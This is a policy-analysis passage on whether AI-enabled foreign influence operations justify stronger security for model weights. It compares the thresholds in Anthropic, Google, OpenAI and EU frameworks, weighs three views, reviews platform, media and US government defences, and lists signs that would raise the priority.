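Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. It has since built a detailed test of influence operations, so it could now set a threshold, although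 a high score on a simulated platform would be a weak basis for one.

The table compares the security the two companies recommend for each kind of risk. Anthropic's entries are recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow them if other companies don't.

| Risk | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | SL2+ | No threshold |
| Cyberattack | SL2+ | No threshold |
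| Chemical and biological weapons | SL2+ | Known weapons: protection against opportunistic theft. New weapons: about SL4 |
| AI research | SL3 if AI greatly speeds it up, SL4 if AI can replace a whole team | About SL4 if AI automates or dramatically speeds it up |

Anthropic and Google both apply their highest security level to AI that does AI research, because whoever stole such a model could use it to build more dangerous ones. Anthropic also applies it to models that could help create new biological and chemical weapons. Google recommends only SL2+ for models that could help with weapons, partly because the people who would gain most from that help are unlikely to be able to steal the model. The same reasoning applies to small influence firms, which would gain a lot from a model's help but are unlikely to be able to steal one.

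The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattack as the four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. Its definition of manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", especially in long conversations where people don't know they are being influenced. That description fits the private operations that takedown reports and the Breakout Scale handle worst.

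The code singles out these risks because advanced models could cause large-scale harm quickly or irreversibly. A sceptic could reply that most influence operations don't cause harm of that kind, and that open-weight models can already run many of them. The code does not set a separate security level for manipulation. It does define the outside criminals that developers should guard against, as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. SL3 is meant to stop almost exactly this class of attacker.

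OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code, so OpenAI and Anthropic must assess manipulation for EU purposes even though their own frameworks omit it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under EU law, and the company acknowledges that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

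Decisions about weight security require knowing what a model adds to the tools a propagandist can already download for free, but the companies' thresholds use other baselines. Google counts the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. A model could easily exceed either threshold and still add nothing to what is freely available. Elsewhere, Google says it may accept weaker security if less protected public models have similar abilities. Nevo and colleagues also list the availability of comparable capabilities as one factor developers should consider when choosing a security level.

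### Three views of the priority

Most of the evidence so far supports the view that influence operations should add little to the case for weight security. Operations are limited more by a lack of audience than by a lack of text, and the states that could steal a frontier model have other models to use. Google's reasons for stopping at SL2+ are similar. The weakness of this view is that its evidence comes from detected operations, most of which used models less capable than those of late 2026.

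Others think influence operations should count for much more, because future models may differ in kind from the ones in those cases. In text conversations, AI already persuades people better than champion debaters do, and Mythos 5.1 got nearly full marks for running a simulated campaign. A model that could befriend thousands of officials, soldiers or exiles would make the history of troll farms a poor guide. The best argument for this view is that if SL5 takes five years, developers have to start on it before anyone can prove that such a model exists.

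Free models have been catching up with frontier models within months. If that continues, securing frontier model weights would only delay the new kind of operation. Platforms and governments could use the delay to prepare, but it would be worth much less than permanently keeping the capability from states.

A third view is that developers need strong weight security anyway, for reasons unrelated to propaganda. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 because AI is becoming part of the American economy, defence and critical infrastructure. If developers reach SL4 or SL5 for those reasons, they also protect against the use of stolen models in influence operations, at no extra cost. Someone who worries mainly about influence operations should then consider where additional spending would help most.

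Even within security, model weights may not be the top priority. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that developers use to build better models. A company can keep its weights in one secure place, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. A rival that learns these techniques can train its own models, including later versions that it wouldn't get by stealing one set of weights.

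This third view seems the most convincing for now, but it assumes that developers will reach SL4 anyway, and they may not. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate AI research but commits to it only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors do the same. If developers don't reach SL4 to prevent engineered epidemics or runaway AI research, the comparatively small harm from propaganda is unlikely to persuade them to.

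### Defences at other steps

AI companies can intervene in the planning and writing of influence operations. They ban accounts and tell each other what they find. A tip from OpenAI, for example, led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign. Bans alone achieve little when operators can switch to a free model that is nearly as good. The information is more useful, because an AI company may see an operation's aims, staff and future targets before the operation publishes anything. The companies could make better use of this information by routinely passing account names and web addresses to platforms, and by warning the people an operation is profiling.

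Platforms act on distribution, where most operations are weakest. Removing a fake account works equally well whether a person, a free model or a stolen one wrote its posts. When X stepped up its removals of Operation Overload's posts, the operators lost most of what they had posted there. But platforms can do little about an article in a real newspaper or a speech at the UN. Outsiders have also found it harder to check the platforms' work since August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow how posts spread.

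Exposing a front organisation destroys something that takes much longer to replace than a post. Exposure also works against operations that use real scholars or journalists, who can withdraw once they know who is behind the work. The effect may not last, since operators can build new sites, as DCWeekly's did. Publicity can also help operators such as the Social Design Agency, which cited Western warnings as evidence of its success. When a website has very few readers, publicity mostly helps its owners. Investigators can reduce this problem by giving realistic estimates of an operation's reach and by directly contacting editors, web hosts and the people involved.

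Support for local media goes to the kind of outlets that influence operations use to reach an audience. At $50 an article, the Central African rate, the $340,000 that Politology spent on placements in one month would pay for 6,800 pieces of independent reporting. An editor with a secure income can more easily refuse a paid article, and a reporter who knows the area is more likely to notice that a quoted expert doesn't exist. These effects are plausible, but nobody has shown how many operations they would stop, and an outlet could accept the support and still sell placements. Media support also takes years to work. Congress had set aside about $268 million for independent media abroad in 2025 before the Trump administration froze foreign aid that January.

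Additional money for countering influence operations would probably do the most good in detecting accounts and sharing evidence, because these work whichever model the operators have. Local media deserve support where a state is already buying coverage, as in parts of Africa and Latin America. When an operation targets a few officials or exiles, warning them directly may be the only thing that helps, and a government is often best placed to do that.

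### What the US government has cut

In October 2024 a video seemed to show someone destroying mail-in ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The next day the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that Russians had made it. An AI company or a journalist could hardly have identified the source as quickly or with as much certainty.

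All three agencies have since cut this kind of work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on these campaigns, and move its main functions elsewhere. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had a budget of about $61 million, had already closed in December 2024 when Congress let its authority lapse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor the following April.

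Officials defended the cuts by citing free speech and efficiency. Rubio accused the State Department's office of helping to censor Americans. Bondi wanted to free resources for more pressing work and prevent abuses by prosecutors, and Gabbard called the intelligence centre redundant. The concern about censorship has some basis, since the Global Engagement Center had funded an organisation that also rated American news sites. A narrower office could avoid most of that concern by identifying foreign operators and warning their targets, without asking platforms to remove what Americans post.

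In 2026 much of the public evidence on foreign campaigns has come from AI companies, security firms, journalists and European agencies such as France's VIGINUM. They can trace websites and accounts, but they can't intercept a foreign agency's communications or tell an official in confidence that a new contact is a spy.

These cuts also weaken Google's argument for moderate security. If society's other defences are the reason not to spend more on protecting a manipulative model, losing some of them is a reason to reconsider. But rebuilding them would probably cost much less than moving a developer to SL4. Unlike better weight security, it would also help against operations that use free models.

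### Signs that should raise the priority

The table lists developments that would strengthen the case for protecting model weights as a defence against influence operations. The thresholds in the last column are judgements about when a change would be too large to dismiss as noise or a temporary lead.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Level that should raise the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion gap between the best closed and open-weight models | One comparison, with a ratio of about 1.45 and wide uncertainty | A ratio of 2 or more in at least two independent experiments |
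| Persistence of AI's persuasion effect | 1.9 of 12.9 points left after five to ten months | At least half left after six months, and only with closed models |
| Ability to run a whole campaign | Mythos 5.1 close to full marks in simulation; no comparable score for an open-weight model | Closed models succeed with real, consenting users where open-weight models fail |
| Lag of open-weight models | About three to ten months, depending on the test | More than 18 months, or an end to new open-weight models near the frontier |
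| Operations that build their own audience | High-rated operations mostly borrowed one from existing outlets | Several Category Four operations in a year that grew from new, AI-run accounts |
| Private operations against officials or exiles | Known attempts, but no measured effect on decisions | A documented case in which an AI persona changed an official decision |
| Stolen weights in propaganda | No publicly known case | A confirmed theft after which a state gave its propagandists the model |

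Some of these signs would also justify more spending on other defences. If AI-run accounts start to build large audiences using free models, influence operations will have become more dangerous, but guarding the weights of closed models would do nothing to reduce that danger. In that case, the money should go to platforms and investigators.

The value of a stolen closed model therefore depends on both how much more persuasive it is than free models and how long they take to catch up. If it persuades twice as well as any free model but they catch up in three months, a thief has little time to use that advantage. With a two-year lead, a state could use the stolen model through a whole election cycle and spend months building each relationship before mentioning politics.
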